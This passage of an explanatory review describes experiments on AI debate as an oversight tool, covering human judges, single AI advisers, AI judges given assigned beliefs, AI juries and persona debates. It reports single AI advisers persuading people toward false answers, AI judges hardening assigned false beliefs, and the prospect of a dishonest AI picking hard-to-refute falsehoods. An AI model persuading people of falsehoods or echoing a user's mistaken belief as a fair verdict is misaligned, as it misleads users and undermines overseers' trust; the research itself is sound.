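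The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The other two groups gained 11 and 4 points after the same procedure, and the gain across all three is about ten. The first group also happened to start with the lowest accuracy, which left it the most room to improve. At the combined switching rates, debate would stop raising average accuracy if about 69% of people started out right, compared with 77% at the rates from the COVID-19 trial.

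Debate brought people with opposite general beliefs closer together, the reverse of polarization. Among the 181 who had chosen the true general statement, the share with the right narrow answer rose from 65% to 70%. Among the 143 who had chosen the false one, it rose from 28% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

| General belief | Started with the right answer | Of these, switched to wrong | Started with the wrong answer | Of these, switched to right |
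|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 117 | 14 (12%) | 64 | 24 (38%) |
| False | 40 | 11 (28%) | 103 | 34 (33%) |

People with a false general belief gave up a right answer more than twice as often as people with a true one. That makes sense, because their right answer didn't fit their other beliefs and may have been a guess. These numbers are small, and Carro and colleagues treat their comparisons between the two kinds of judge as descriptive.

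### The single adviser

About four in ten people who started out right ended up wrong after questioning a single AI, and about four in ten who started out wrong ended up right. The AI was about as persuasive when it argued for the false answer as for the true one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports that being right gave human advisers a clearer advantage than it gave AI advisers. Having been helpful earlier also made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human ones.

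The single AI also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, while their accuracy slipped to 49%. If those ratings are read as probabilities, their overconfidence grew from 6 points to 25. Among the 92 people who read a debate, average confidence rose from 58 to 68, but accuracy rose more, so their overconfidence fell from 17 points to 10.

The direct comparison between debate and consultancy is weaker than these results suggest. The final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, differ by little more than one standard error, and the consultancy group started ten points ahead. The groups' tasks also differed, since people could question the single AI but only read the debate.

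### Related questions

Someone who has learned something from a debate should also do better on related questions, so another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same subject. Before the debate, 50.6% were right about the first question. Afterwards, 58.4% were right about the second, which is not reliably better than guessing because the plausible range runs from 49% to 67%.

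Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, because accuracy was almost the same on related questions (58.4%) as on the question people had read about (57.6%). But that comparison is so uncertain that the true accuracy on related questions could be more than ten points higher or lower. The experiment doesn't show whether someone who learns that Concorde existed then reasons better about supersonic flight in general.

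### Filtering, voting and talking it over

Confidence after a debate helped predict whether an answer was correct. Of the answers the researchers examined, 61.3% were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of 75 or more and 75.0% of those at 85 or more. Only 27.6% of the answers met the higher threshold, so relying on it would leave most questions undecided.

Voting also helped. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 sets of three and worked out how each set would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of sets before the debates and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to the votes of more confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a gain of only two sets in each case.

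A vote magnifies whatever tendency the voters already have. If three people are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is right when all three are or when exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, or about 65%

If each person is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 35%, so voting lowers accuracy. In the trial, sets in which most people held the false general belief were right only 42% of the time after the debate, or 44% with weighted votes.

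Discussion did not clearly improve on the accuracy people had gained from reading. In one experiment, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a coordinator present, and accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, a difference of one person. In the other, each person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose by about five points in both. Discussion did far more than a written briefing in the New Haven poll, possibly because people there had a weekend and a panel of experts to question.

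### AI judges that hold on to their beliefs

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 judgments from several AI models acting as judges, which they considered weaker than the debaters. Most of these models could already answer correctly, so to create mistaken judges, the researchers told a model to accept either the true or the false general statement and to set aside its other knowledge. They allowed it to change its position if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

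The table shows how often each model chose the right answer before and after a debate.

| AI judge | Given the true belief | Given the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further toward the belief they had been given, whether it was true or false. This looks like the attitude polarization that Lord and colleagues reported. Claude's shifts in the table are small enough to be due to chance, but they were larger when it answered a related question after the debate. On that question, judges given the true belief went from 88.9% to 96.5%, and judges given the false one went from 14.6% to 5.6%. All seven later experiments with groups of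 AI judges showed the same pattern.

It was not universal, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some of their mistaken judges. It may also be weak evidence about reasoning, because a model instructed to answer from a given perspective may keep to that perspective only because it was told to. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions conflicted, and that some of the results may reflect how models handle the conflict. People's general beliefs in this trial were mostly weak guesses that a good argument could change, so a model with a firm instruction is a poor stand-in for them.

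The result matters for a service that tells its AI judge what the user thinks. A user who mistakenly believes that nobody has captured an image of a black hole might get a verdict that agrees with her and take it as the outcome of a fair debate. The judge's confidence would not help her spot the error, because judges with a false belief were usually less confident when they chose the right answer than when they chose the wrong one.

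Without an assigned belief, the same five models were initially right between 85% and 93% of the time. Debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three much smaller models did worse after a debate and were strongly affected by which side went first. Google's Gemma-3-4b was right 68% of the time when the true side opened and 27% when the false side did.

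### Juries of AI judges

The researchers also had AI judges discuss a debate in juries of three or seven. In each jury, either the true or the false general belief had a one-judge majority. In juries made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the majority usually had more influence. In three-member juries that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8%.

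Outnumbered judges with the true belief also abandoned their answer more often than outnumbered judges with the false one. The rates were 25.8% and 17.7% in juries of three, and 16.5% and 8.6% in juries of seven. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the 2018 proposal's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for that is thin, because the gap in juries of three could be chance and the judges with the false belief may have followed their instructions more rigidly.

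Juries that mixed five different models reversed the pattern. In mixed juries of seven, outnumbered judges who held the true belief gave it up 11.1% of the time, while outnumbered judges who held the false belief switched to the true one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised these juries' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Members of the mixed juries also had different demographic profiles, so the trial can't show whether the models or the profiles made the difference. Adding more judges did not reliably help any kind of jury.

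Requiring three copies of Claude to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But about 4% of these juries never agreed, and the researchers counted them as wrong, which could explain much of the drop.

Carro and colleagues call the jury results preliminary and add two cautions about the whole trial. The questions were difficult only because they were unfamiliar, and a debate over a long chain of reasoning might go differently. The debaters also had to defend answers the researchers had written, whereas a dishonest AI that could choose its own falsehood would pick one that is hard to refute. The trial therefore measures how well debate works on average, not how well it works against such an AI.

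### AI personas on contested opinions

The people in this trial had little reason to care whether they were right about mirror molecules. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, tested AI debate on subjects people do care about, such as abortion, universal basic income and animal testing. Forty people at a university explored eight such topics. For four, they used a system in which GPT-4 played several characters, such as a teacher or a small-business owner, who discussed the question in turn. For the other four, they used a search tool that displayed arguments for and against in two columns. An eye tracker recorded what they read.

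The debate did no better than the search tool. After adjusting for the number of characters on each side, people gave 52.6% of their attention to opposing arguments in the debate and 54.7% with the search tool. On average they moved slightly away from their original view with both systems, but the typical person did not move at all.

Part of the reason may be that people could choose the characters. They picked about one more who agreed with them than who disagreed, much as Taber and Lodge's students had chosen arguments from like-minded groups. Shi and colleagues excluded sessions in which people heard only one side from the main comparison, which probably makes the debate system look better than it was. People who picked more opposing characters changed their views more (a correlation of 0.38), but they may have been more open to persuasion to begin with.

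People who scored as less open-minded on a questionnaire generally read less of the opposing side, but this tendency seemed weaker when they used the debate. This "buffering effect" was the more hopeful finding, but it fell short of statistical significance on both measures (p = .085 and .15). In interviews, people said the characters were easier to read and relate to than documents, though some trusted the documents more and found long debates repetitive. GPT-4 had no access to sources during the study because looking them up made it too slow.

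Shi and colleagues, like Grimes, warn against staging debates on questions with a clear scientific answer, such as whether the Earth is flat. They would make some exceptions, such as for a teacher who wants to understand what flat-Earthers believe in order to answer them.

### Other ways to present a disagreement

More recent studies have mostly had people talk with one AI instead of showing them two. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans talked with a chatbot that went against what they expected of each party, either by taking their own party's side and disagreeing with them or by taking the other party's side and agreeing with them. This reduced polarization. An AI debate with one advocate for each party would confirm people's expectations, which may be a reason to assign advocates to positions rather than parties.

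In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, participants argued one side of a debate with an AI instead of just listening. They were told the task was a role-playing game to collect opinions for training AI, and were assigned to argue for or against their own view. The typical conversation lasted 16 minutes and ended with the AI commenting on the person's arguments. Participants rated the mental effort at 7.0 out of 9, compared with 6.4 among people who did a writing task without AI, so this approach takes more effort than reading a debate and may suit fewer people.

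None of these three studies of political opinion can show whether people's views became more accurate, since most of the questions have no agreed answer. Carro and colleagues left political topics out of their trial for that reason and plan to study them separately with other measures, such as bias and fairness.
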